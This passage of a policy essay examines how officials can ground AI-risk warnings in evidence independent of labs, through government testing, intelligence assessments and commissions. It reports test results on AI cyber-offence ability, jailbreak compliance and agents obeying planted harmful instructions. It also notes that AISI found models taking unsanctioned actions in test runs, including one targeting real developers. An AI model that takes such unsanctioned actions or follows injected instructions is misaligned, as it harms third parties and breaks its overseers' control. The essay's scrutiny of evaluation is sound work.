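A disclosure rule can also lead people to avoid conflicts. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sunita Sah and George Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict of interest, and more declined when they would have to disclose it. The advisers in the coin experiment had no such choice. A congressional office usually has one, at least in principle, because it can hire and pay its own expert, but Congress has rarely provided the money. Zwetsloot told Politico that he hoped for a day when programmes like Horizon's were "no longer necessary".

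Congress once had a public source of such expertise, the Office of Technology Assessment, which it stopped funding in 1995. Will (2026) reports in *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* that in November 2026 members of both parties introduced a new bill to revive it. Earlier attempts have failed, and a revived office would still need the labs' cooperation to learn much about unreleased models, but its staff would have no private donor to disclose.

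## Government-run testing

Publicly paid staff would still have to learn about unreleased models from the companies that build them. Britain and the United States have tried to reduce that dependence by setting up government bodies that do their own testing. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) started in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department and also had "safety" in its original name. An official who cites one of their results asks listeners to trust a public laboratory instead of a company. How well this answers an accusation of capture depends on how the laboratory got the model and who was involved in the test.

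### How a government test works

In both Britain and the United States, a company can refuse to give government testers access to its models. In an October 2025 answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a British minister told Parliament that AISI worked "in voluntary collaboration with leading AI developers" and had tested over 30 models. CAISI relies on agreements with individual companies. Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements when Google, Microsoft and xAI signed theirs in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), and the agreements allow tests before and after release. Researchers at RUSI, a British defence think tank, found that access varied enormously between companies, countries and individual deals, according to Compare the Cloud's *RUSI report finds AI safety evaluations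 riddled with security gaps*.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) designs and runs its own tests, as it explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The UK government originally justified this in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* by arguing that developers' own safety research followed no common standard and that only governments had the sensitive knowledge needed to test for national security risks.

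For one set of tests, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the AI Security Institute (AISI) and CAISI non-public tools and details of their safeguards along with their models. AISI credited this help and said the collaboration was meant to inform governments and help the companies strengthen their systems. Sharing findings with the companies is sensible engineering, because they can't fix weaknesses they don't know about. But the collaboration also means that a critic can fairly describe some government tests as joint projects with the lab.

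A single score means little, so testers give successive models the same tasks and the same limit on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. This shows whether a new model does more than the last one. Testers also estimate how long each task would take a human expert, which shows roughly how much skilled labour the model could replace.

A company that can comment on a draft of the results also has a chance to soften the wording before publication. In its best-known evaluation, of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, AISI could have added a sentence saying whether Anthropic had read a draft, but it did not.

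AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so its results reach ministers easily, but Members of Parliament have a harder time getting them. In a January 2026 answer printed in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the government declined to give a "running commentary" on which models it was testing. The House of Commons Business and Trade Committee (2026) asked in July to meet AISI, and nobody confirmed the request until September, when the committee wrote to AISI's director to press for urgent arrangements. A legislator who wants to base a warning on AISI's work may therefore have to wait until AISI or a minister publishes it.

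### The test of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but declined to release it to the public. The company's internal testing had found that the model could discover software weaknesses faster and on a larger scale than any existing tool or human effort, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. Anthropic instead gave a small group of companies access through Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws in important software.

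The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of some of the largest American banks to the Treasury and warned them about the model. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) first reported the meeting on April 10. Anthropic said it had discussed the model with US officials before the release, but Bloomberg's account mentions no government test. AISI published its results some days after the meeting. On the public record, the first official warning about Mythos relied on evidence from an AI lab, as Senator Murphy's warning had five months earlier.

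Bessent and Powell were nevertheless harder to accuse of doing Anthropic's marketing when they repeated its warning, because the Trump administration was fighting the company in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. People familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that Powell's presence signalled a concern about the whole financial system, separate from that dispute.

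Results from the AI Security Institute (AISI) were public by April 14. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. The first used self-contained security challenges, in which a model has to find a weakness in a target system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

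The second kind of test used simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long chain of actions. AISI estimated that a person would need about 20 hours for its 32-step exercise, "The Last Ones". Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview did not complete a second network, "Cooling Tower", which simulates industrial control equipment. AISI noted that it got stuck on the exercise's ordinary office computing, so the failure was weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

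A model that finished three out of ten attempts could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The finding that a model can complete the whole exercise is therefore much firmer than any estimate of how often it would.

The networks were also easier targets than many real ones. They had no active defenders and lacked some common defensive tools, and actions that would have set off an alarm carried no penalty. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once someone had given it access to the network, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

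Anthropic had claimed a leap in Mythos's ability to find weaknesses and work out how to exploit them. AISI's results supported the claim that the model was much better at carrying out attacks, but only for poorly defended networks. AISI used its own prepared targets, so its results did not address Anthropic's most alarming claim, that Mythos could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

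A later review by the research group Epoch AI, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), combined about fifteen sets of tests, including AISI's, and placed Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Most of those tests measured how well models exploit known weaknesses, and Epoch was less sure that Mythos was much better at finding new ones. Companies in the project reported far more serious flaws that spring, but Anthropic had put up to $100 million of computing credit into the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with that much funding. In curl, a heavily audited piece of software, Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

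The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that AISI had since received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's partners had been using this stronger version since April 7, so AISI's first published result described a weaker model than the one already in use. Nothing suggests that Anthropic intended this, and the mistake made the danger look smaller, but it shows that a government test can only measure the version the company provides.

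### How ministers and sceptics used the result

On April 15, Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, and Dan Jarvis, the security minister, published an open letter to business leaders, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026). They cited AISI's finding that Mythos was "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any model it had previously assessed. They wrote that the institute gave the government an "independently verified, robust assessment", and mentioned OpenAI's expansion of its own cybersecurity access programme as a sign that the change was not limited to one company. They asked firms to discuss cyber risk at board level, obtain a basic security certificate and sign up for government alerts.

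This is the clearest example of the practice, because a minister could warn companies about an Anthropic model without asking them to believe Anthropic. The advice also fitted the evidence, since weakly defended companies lack basic precautions, and a firm that followed it would benefit even if Mythos turned out to be less capable than advertised.

The letter was less precise about speed. Kendall and Jarvis wrote that AISI judged frontier model capabilities to be doubling every 4 months, compared with every 8 months before. AISI's published estimate from February was 4.7 months, and it measured the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete, which is much narrower than general capabilities. Readers could easily have taken the letter to mean that AI was becoming twice as good at everything every 4 months.

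Ofcom, the communications regulator, told operators of essential services that AISI had found Mythos "incrementally more capable" than earlier models at exploiting weaknesses, where the ministers had written "substantially". Both words have some basis in AISI's post, which reported "continued improvement" on the separate challenges and "significant improvement" on the simulated attacks. An opponent could still cite the difference between the two letters as a sign of exaggeration. Jarvis mentioned the test again the following week in the UK government's *Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026* (2026), but said only that AISI had tested Mythos and was working with a range of companies.

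The best evidence that the test shifted a sceptic's view comes from Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI companies' claims. Newport's *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?* recounts that Marcus had earlier collected reactions from security researchers who were unimpressed by the flaws Anthropic said Mythos had found. After AISI published its results, Marcus accepted in *Claude Mythos, evaluated* that the model "really does arm attackers to a greater degree" than its predecessors, and agreed that organisations should improve their security at once. He also took the result as proof that some commentators had frightened people too much, and thought the media had "somewhat oversold" the model. He was still sceptical of Anthropic, but he now accepted the risk as real and disputed its size.

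The developer Simon Willison (2026) treated the evaluation as independent support for Anthropic, writing that it "backs up Anthropic's claims" about finding security weaknesses, although AISI had not shown that much. The law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* credited AISI with confirming some of Anthropic's claims and debunking extreme fears. The security specialist Bruce Schneier focused on Anthropic's control of the evidence. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, he pointed out that the security company Aisle had reproduced many of Anthropic's published examples with smaller public models, and he asked for as much data as possible to be shared.

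These reactions don't show what legislators thought, and Marcus is one person. But the argument changed after the test. In November 2025, LeCun could dismiss an Anthropic report as dubious, and nobody outside the company could check it. By late April 2026, critics of the Mythos warnings also had to address AISI's figures.

Decisions also followed the test, though it didn't cause most of them. In May, the White House was preparing to vet powerful models before release. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) attributed this reversal to Mythos and to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had matched Mythos. American officials had begun acting before AISI published anything. The link is closer in Britain, where ministers cited the test in their letter, but the letter only asked businesses to do things the government already recommended.

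### American tests and Chinese models

According to the AI Law Wiki (2026), CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some on models that companies had not yet released. CAISI's director, Chris Fall, called "independent, rigorous measurement science" essential to understanding what frontier AI means for national security. Only part of this work is public, and some of the most detailed public results are for a foreign competitor.

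In September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation comparing three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The best American model did better on almost every test. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were also about 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow harmful instructions planted in the material they were working with.

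DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that make a model work, so CAISI could test them without depending on the lab or asking its permission, and anyone with enough computing power can repeat the tests. Suspicion falls instead on the government, whose Commerce Department promotes American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick greeted the evaluation by declaring that "American AI dominates". Eric Hartford, a developer of open models, accused CAISI of turning open science into a security scare.

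Sceptical readers can check CAISI's figures on China, but they have to take AISI's word on Mythos. An agency's choice of what to test and publish is harder to check. Accurate tests can still mislead if the agency publishes mostly unfavourable results about a rival country's models and keeps most results about domestic ones private. A CAISI finding that a Chinese model had overtaken the American ones would be more persuasive because it would be unwelcome to the department that published it.

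Secrecy became a larger problem in August 2026, when the White House told a few companies how it planned to review powerful models before release but declined to publish the method. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among those at the briefing. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026) reported that the companies left out were also worried and might not volunteer for a review they knew little about.

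A columnist for Semafor objected that nobody approves medicines by secret methods. He also suspected that the government had little to hide yet, because the science of testing was new. One reason to keep some test questions secret is that a company could otherwise train its model to pass them. But when the companies under review know the rules and the public does not, an official who cites a passing or failing grade invites the accusation of capture that government testing was meant to answer.

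### Access that a company can withdraw

The British system weakened in September 2026. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved Glasswing partners on September 1 without first giving it to AISI. The newspaper said no company had previously withheld a major model from AISI before launch. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that comparable American organisations did get access, and that the EU's cybersecurity agency received the older Mythos 5. Anthropic gave no public explanation. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that the decision caused concern inside the institute, and British officials feared a wider protectionist turn among American companies.

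Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that, some months earlier, a minister had praised AISI in Parliament as one of the only laboratories in the world to engage with every frontier company before release, and had named Mythos as an example. After September, ministers could not say the same about Mythos 5.1, because Anthropic had reportedly withheld access to it from AISI. The model also had relaxed safeguards, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which made an outside test more useful.

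Even when companies cooperate, voluntary access gives a government laboratory a reason to avoid embarrassing them, because it depends on their goodwill. Nobody has shown that AISI softened a finding for this reason, and the caveats it attached to the Mythos result were, if anything, inconvenient for both Anthropic and alarmed ministers. But the incentive alone is enough for a determined critic to allege capture.

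AISI also cannot stop a release. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* reports a House of Lords debate in which one peer said that the institute had found ways around the safeguards of Mythos and of Anthropic's Fable 5 before launch, and that the company had released the model anyway. The peer wanted legislation to strengthen AISI's position. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has defended the voluntary system without ruling out a law.

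A legal right of access would remove the most obvious form of dependence, at least for companies that want to do business in Britain. Some questions about influence would remain, because testers and advisers could still move to companies. The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked the government whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, and in the same letter raised a concern about Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the Prime Minister, who had accepted a global lobbying role.

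AISI's credibility also depends on its own competence. In August 2026, it disclosed that models had taken 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs, including Mythos 5's targeting of real software developers, as iTnews reported in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### From a test result to a forecast

An AGI warning usually includes a claim about the future, but tests measure models that already exist. In May, the AI Security Institute wrote that its evidence did not show how the pace of progress would change, when AI would reach any particular level of capability, or how the models would perform against well-defended systems.

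AISI estimates the length of the tasks that a model can complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, the estimate was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months for the best models. By February 2026, it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months. Data on software tasks from METR, a private evaluator, implied a similar rate.

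A rough calculation shows how badly such a trend can mislead. Getting from 16 minutes to 8 hours takes a thirtyfold increase, so

months needed = doubling time × log₂(480 / 16) ≈ 4.9 × doubling time.

Extrapolating from Sonnet 4.5 would put 8-hour tasks at the end of 2028 under the November estimate and in August 2027 under the February estimate. By May 2026, Mythos Preview was completing all six of AISI's longest tasks, each estimated at 8 hours or more, on every attempt. The projected dates are only illustrative, because Sonnet 4.5 may not have been exactly on the trend, but both are more than a year too late.

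The error makes AI progress look slower than it was, so it does not support the view that AGI warnings are exaggerated. It does mean that an official should not present a doubling time as a timetable. AISI had few models to fit its curve to and only six tasks at the long end, and the newest models had almost reached the limit of what the test could measure. Cybersecurity is also only one skill, and a model could become superhuman at it while remaining poor at other work that AGI would have to do.

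An official can still use the result honestly in an AGI warning by separating what the test found from any prediction about AGI. Public testers found that a model could do something in April 2026 that no earlier model had done. Whether AGI will follow soon is a judgement that needs other evidence. Kendall and Jarvis mostly kept to this, telling businesses to prepare for rapid improvement over the next year without using the test to predict AGI.

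### Congress asks who will do the research

Members of the House Science Committee raised the question of outside influence in a letter of December 14, 2023, to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was still setting up the US institute that later became CAISI. *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023), from Rep. Valerie Foushee's office, lists the signers as Republicans Frank Lucas, Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte and Democrats Zoe Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Foushee.

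The six signers complained that NIST had announced no competition for its research grants. They also criticized the field the grants would fund, writing that outside groups working on AI safety often "hide behind secrecy" and "fail to provide evidence of their claims". *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* identifies the expected partner as RAND, whose ties to Open Philanthropy had just become news.

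The signers wanted NIST to take its time and do the testing properly, not to abandon it, and neither party could dismiss their letter as an attack by the other. The letter shows that a government laboratory set up to answer accusations of capture can face the same accusations itself. If a foundation's favoured researchers win the contracts without competition or fill the senior posts, the government's name on a report will not reassure anyone who distrusts the foundation. Some NIST staff reportedly raised the concern about senior posts when the institute prepared to hire a researcher with effective altruist ties. An open competition with published criteria would have been an easy way to answer the signers' complaint.

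### The auditors of December 2026

The newest American arrangement gives outside examiners a larger role but lets the companies choose them. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic had each agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31 to monitor model safety. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company is also to form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls by then. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and each company will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day.

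These dates make a September accord somewhat more concrete. Gold and Talcott (2026), in *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact*, described the accord as raising questions about enforcement. The commitments remain voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.

For an official who wants evidence that does not depend on a lab, an auditor has one clear advantage over AISI and CAISI. It could examine a company's internal practices over many months, whereas a government tester may see a single model for a few weeks. Private evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research already have some of the necessary skills. But the company will be the auditor's client. Financial auditors also have the companies they audit as clients, and that system works as well as it does partly because the law sets standards for auditors and punishes them for signing false accounts.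 The White House commitments so far contain no comparable standards or penalties.

The terms reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* do not require anyone to publish the auditors' findings or send them to CAISI. The same White House statement said that officials and the companies had together "reiterated the government's assessment" that recent AI discoveries in cryptography posed no immediate and widespread threat. That assessment may well be right, but the public was given no test results to check it against. Unless the companies agree to let auditors report directly to the government, officials will need permission from the company that paid for an audit to quote it, and their warnings will again rest on evidence from the labs.

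## Intelligence assessments and classified briefings

Intelligence agencies can learn about AI without companies' cooperation. They intercept messages, recruit informants and photograph data centres from space, so an official who cites their findings may not need to trust a lab. This advantage is largest for foreign programmes. The law limits what American agencies may gather about domestic companies, so they mostly learn about an unreleased American model as CAISI does, by asking the company that built it.

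### How analysts reach a judgement

Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2015), forbids American intelligence analysts to shape an assessment to suit an audience, an agenda or a policy. They must describe the quality of their sources, including any motive or bias these may have, and distinguish evidence from assumptions. If they depart from an earlier judgement, they must explain why. An ombudsman hears complaints from analysts who think politics has distorted a report.

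The directive also gives words of probability fixed meanings. "Unlikely" means 20 to 45%, "likely" means 55 to 80%, and "almost certain" means 95 to 99%. Analysts state their confidence in a separate sentence, because it depends on the quality of the evidence. If they wrote that AGI was likely before 2031, they would mean a probability of 55 to 80%. They might add that they had low confidence in this judgement because most of the evidence came from companies that sell AI, and a critic could then hardly accuse them of overlooking the labs' interests.

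The most formal U.S. intelligence assessment is the National Intelligence Estimate. Often a policymaker or congressional committee requests one. A senior analyst drafts it, and agency representatives review the draft before the agency heads approve it. An agency that disagrees can record its dissent in the text. U.S. intelligence agencies do not appear to have published such an estimate on AGI.

### Citing a classified briefing

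Most estimates stay classified, and a member of Congress who has read one cannot simply quote it. She can cite an unclassified version, ask the agency to clear a particular sentence, or question an agency head in an open hearing. The Senate Intelligence Committee can also vote to release classified material, and if the president objects, the question can go to the full Senate. The Constitution protects members from prosecution for what they say in debate, but their own chamber can punish them.

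Remarks by Senator Mark Warner, the committee's vice-chair, show what can go wrong when a legislator relays a secret finding. According to The Next Web (2026), Warner described on June 11, 2026, what he had heard from General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications and breaks codes. Warner said Rudd had told him that Anthropic's Mythos model, in a test, "broke into almost all of our classified systems" within hours.

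An unnamed official then gave the Associated Press a narrower account, published in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems, Official Says*. The official said that Mythos had found some weaknesses within hours, but that this did not mean it had been able to exploit them in that time. Warner had a better source than a company's press release, but the public had only a general's remark, reported secondhand, and an anonymous correction, and could check neither.

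The test also depended on Anthropic, which had worked on it with the intelligence agencies. Defense One (2026) described a report in June that the NSA's testers had lost access to Mythos, because their authority to use it came through Anthropic's Project Glasswing.

### What the agencies have published about AGI

The easiest American document to cite is the Annual Threat Assessment, an unclassified survey that intelligence agencies present to Congress. Gabbard (2026), then director of national intelligence, presented the latest to senators in March alongside the heads of the CIA, the NSA and other agencies. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes AI as a major theme of the assessment, mainly because of its use in combat and economic importance. According to Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, the document treats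 AI as a component of national power and China as the main competitor.

An official can quote the assessment's passages about China to show that AI matters to national security, but someone who wants faster AI development and fewer rules can quote the same passages. The assessment offers little support for an AGI warning, which usually includes the claim that a country's own systems could do grave harm.

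Congress created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior defence officials in Section 1535 of the 2026 defence authorisation law (reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535*, 2025). The committee must analyse where AI models are heading and which technologies could enable AGI, assess whether adversaries are pursuing AGI, and examine whether humans will be able to override advanced systems. The deputy secretary of defense must report to Congress by January 31, 2027, and publish the unclassified part of the report.

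Republican Senator Mike Rounds's original proposal, the U.S. Senate bill *S. 2604* (2025), called the body the "Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee". Congress dropped AGI from the name but kept it in the committee's duties. As Lawfare points out, the law never defines the term, so the committee could report on AGI without specifying how capable a system must be to qualify.

Critics who allege capture could also question the committee's membership. Most seats belong to named officials, but the defense secretary may add representatives of defense "innovation centers", and the law's definition of an innovation ecosystem includes private companies. ARI, an advocacy group that campaigns for AI safeguards, lists the section among its policy wins. Neither fact shows that anyone has captured the committee. A report that named its sources and recorded disagreements would be easier to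 defend.

The rest of the law is less useful to an official who wants to warn about AGI. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold count nearly two dozen AI provisions in it, many of which aim to speed up the Pentagon's use of AI. Section 6601, one of the intelligence provisions, requires the NSA's AI Security Center to write guidance on protecting advanced AI from foreign theft and sabotage, so it covers threats to the labs rather than dangers the labs might create.

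British agencies have been similarly cautious. In May 2025 the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published an assessment of AI and cyberattacks up to 2027. It used a fixed scale of probability words like the American one, but it was about hacking rather than AGI. Ken McCallum, the head of the domestic security service MI5, went further that October. He said his service was looking at future risks from autonomous AI systems that might evade human control, but added that he was not forecasting "Hollywood movie scenarios". He acknowledged the risk of hype before anyone could accuse him of it, but gave no probability or date.

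### Ben Buchanan's forecast

The best-known claim about the American government's view of AGI came from Ben Buchanan, who had just left government after serving as President Biden's special adviser on AI. On March 4, 2025, he appeared on Ezra Klein's New York Times podcast, in an episode called "The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming". He said he was not sure that a system able to do almost any mental task would quite arrive within four years, but he expected something like it. Understanding AI's *Nobody knows what to do about AGI* describes him as trying to persuade journalists, policymakers and anyone else who would listen.

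Buchanan could answer the suspicion that he was repeating lab hype by pointing out that he had no model to sell and had watched AI systems improve from inside the White House. But he did not produce a government estimate with a probability, a confidence level or a dissent, so listeners had to trust his judgement. He also told Klein that AI was the first revolutionary technology that the Defense Department had not funded. The government knew a great deal about nuclear weapons and early computing because it was paying for the work. By his account, it had no such inside view of AI, which makes the episode's title too strong.

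He could also be accused of philanthropic capture, because before joining the White House he had worked at the Georgetown think tank that Jason Matheny founded almost entirely with Open Philanthropy's money.

Presenting the forecast as the government's view also gave critics a new target. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, cited the interview when it called the government the "chief enabler" of American AI firms under both Biden and Trump. On this view, official belief in AGI shows how closely the state and the companies work together, and gives governments an excuse to neglect the harm AI is doing now. A warning meant to sound independent of the labs can therefore strengthen the suspicion that officials and labs think alike.

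### The letter from Hassan and Ernst

Senators Maggie Hassan and Joni Ernst responded more quietly to the Anthropic cyberattack report that had alarmed Chris Murphy. On December 2, 2025, they wrote to Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House. The letter (Office of Senator Hassan, 2025) has nine footnotes, eight of which cite Anthropic's report. The senators begin by attributing claims with phrases such as "according to Anthropic", but soon state the company's claims as facts, including that Claude had carried out 80 to 90% of the operation by itself.

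Some of the senators' six questions could still have produced evidence from outside Anthropic. They asked when the company had told the government, which agencies were investigating, whether the attackers had targeted American agencies, and whether Cairncross knew of similar cases. They wanted answers by January 9, 2026. If investigators had confirmed the attack from their own records, later warnings would not have had to depend on Anthropic's account.

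Friedman (2025), in *Senators urge NCD Cairncross to lead in coordinating government response*, covered the letter as an ordinary request for government action. The letter relied on the same report as Murphy's post, but it does not seem to have drawn a public attack like Yann LeCun's on Murphy. Having a signer from each party may have helped. But defenders of open models also had little reason to object to the letter, since Hassan and Ernst asked questions about Chinese hackers, while Murphy had demanded regulation in a post about AI destroying humanity. Few people outside the trade press would have read the letter, either. Its quiet reception is therefore only weak evidence that the letter's form protected it.

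### The NSA and the encryption findings

Exactly a year later, Cairncross's office issued its own warning with the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some encryption now in use. The three agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA separately told operators of classified networks to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption, which should withstand future quantum computers.

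The government got its information from the labs. VandeHei (2026) writes in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI about unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. The labs had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, and that the companies had then consulted the government closely about "what to disclose and when".

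The warning therefore relied on lab-derived evidence, although three agencies had put their names to it. It was still better supported than Murphy's, because NSA mathematicians can check a mathematical weakness once someone shows it to them. An account of a hacking campaign was harder for them to check when the records were on a company's servers.

Outsiders had much less information. Paoletto (2026), in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*, notes that the NSA did not name the affected systems or describe the discoveries. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, complained that the agency responsible for civilian encryption standards had said almost nothing. As he understood it, the experts who knew more had promised secrecy and risked losing access to further information if they spoke. The public therefore had to rely on the NSA, which many cryptographers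 distrust, partly because evidence emerged in 2013 that it had promoted a random-number generator with a probable back door.

The warning also lacked most of what makes a formal assessment credible, including probabilities and recorded dissents. The agencies' statement on the NSA website begins with praise for the "extraordinary prosperity and opportunity" that American technology has created. Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, endorsed the government's push the same day. Three days later, the administration and the labs coordinated statements to calm fears after a week of conflicting warnings, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026). Coordination is sensible when a careless disclosure could help attackers, but it makes the government and the labs harder to tell apart.

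Some of the confusion came from other research Anthropic had published that week, on the mathematics behind two of the new standards the NSA wanted people to adopt. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) linked the NSA's advice to that research, but the labs later said the weaknesses they had reported were unrelated to it. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to upgrade quickly.

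It is also unclear what the government asked of the labs. VandeHei reports that the administration asked them to pause this line of research, while Barrett (2026) reports in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA has disputed such accounts. VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, the government may have been much tougher on the labs than its critics believe, but it gets no credit for this because the public can't see the reviews.

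### When an assessment is wrong

The standard cautionary example about secret evidence is the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, which judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The agencies wrote it in about three weeks, shortly before Congress voted to authorise war. In 2004 the Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that most of the key judgements were overstated or were not supported by the underlying intelligence.

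The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented on Iraq's nuclear programme, and the Energy Department's experts doubted that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were meant for enriching uranium. The classified estimate recorded these objections, but the public version dropped many of the caveats and did not name the agencies that disagreed. An official who quotes only the summary of an AI assessment could mislead people in the same way, even if the analysts did their work properly.

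The Senate committee and a presidential commission that reported in 2005 found no evidence that officials had forced analysts to change their judgements, although people often remember the episode as one in which politicians ordered analysts to lie. The commission did think the atmosphere had discouraged scepticism. In Britain, the Butler review of 2004 also found no deliberate distortion, but judged that the government's published dossier had stretched the intelligence to its limits.

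One cause that is especially relevant to AI was American analysts' dependence on a source they could not properly question themselves. The claim that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories came largely from a German intelligence informant known as "Curveball". The analysts relied on the Germans' reports of what he said, and he turned out to have invented the story. An agency that knows a model only through its developer's reports is in a similar position, although a lab has more to lose from being caught lying than Curveball did.

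Congress ordered reforms in 2004 that led to Directive 203, but rules cannot remove political pressure. In May 2025, Gabbard dismissed the two leaders of the National Intelligence Council, which writes the national estimates. Just over a week earlier, the government had released a council memo that contradicted President Trump's claims about a Venezuelan gang. Her office said she was fighting politicisation. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, an analyst asked whether American AI is dangerous might well remember them.

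### The task force under Jay Clayton

In October 2026, Trump put Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor, in charge of a new AI task force. Its name includes "Super Intelligence", which the administration uses for all kinds of AI, so officials who cite its work will have to explain that the task force is not only about superintelligence. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden role in AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice of Clayton, who oversees the agency. He also considers the NSA the only federal body with the skill and staff to test the top models and handle an encryption crisis.

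If the task force moves more testing to the NSA, officials may get better evidence but the public may see less of it, since CAISI publishes at least some of its results. Clayton's two roles are also in tension, because he is responsible for analysts who must not tailor their findings to policy and he leads a group that helps make policy on the same subject. On December 5 he called cooperation between the labs and the government "essential to America's commercial leadership and our national security". If his agencies found American models safe, people would have reason to suspect that the assessment served commercial leadership. He could reduce that suspicion by commissioning a National Intelligence Estimate on AGI and publishing a summary that included the dissents.

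## Bipartisan commissions and government-commissioned studies

Intelligence agencies answer to the president, so his opponents can suspect that the agencies' findings serve his policy. A commission is meant to avoid this suspicion by having people from both parties, often including some from outside government, study a question and sign a joint report. Governments also pay private firms for studies, which gain some official standing but lack a commission's bipartisan membership.

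### How a commission is meant to protect a finding

The 9/11 Commission is the standard American example of a successful bipartisan commission. Congress created it by law in November 2002, told it what to investigate, and gave it the power to subpoena witnesses. The president and congressional leaders chose ten members, five from each party. Taxpayers paid for it, at about $15 million, so no company or foundation could threaten to withdraw its support. The commission interviewed more than 1,200 people and questioned senior officials at public hearings. All ten members signed the report in July 2004.

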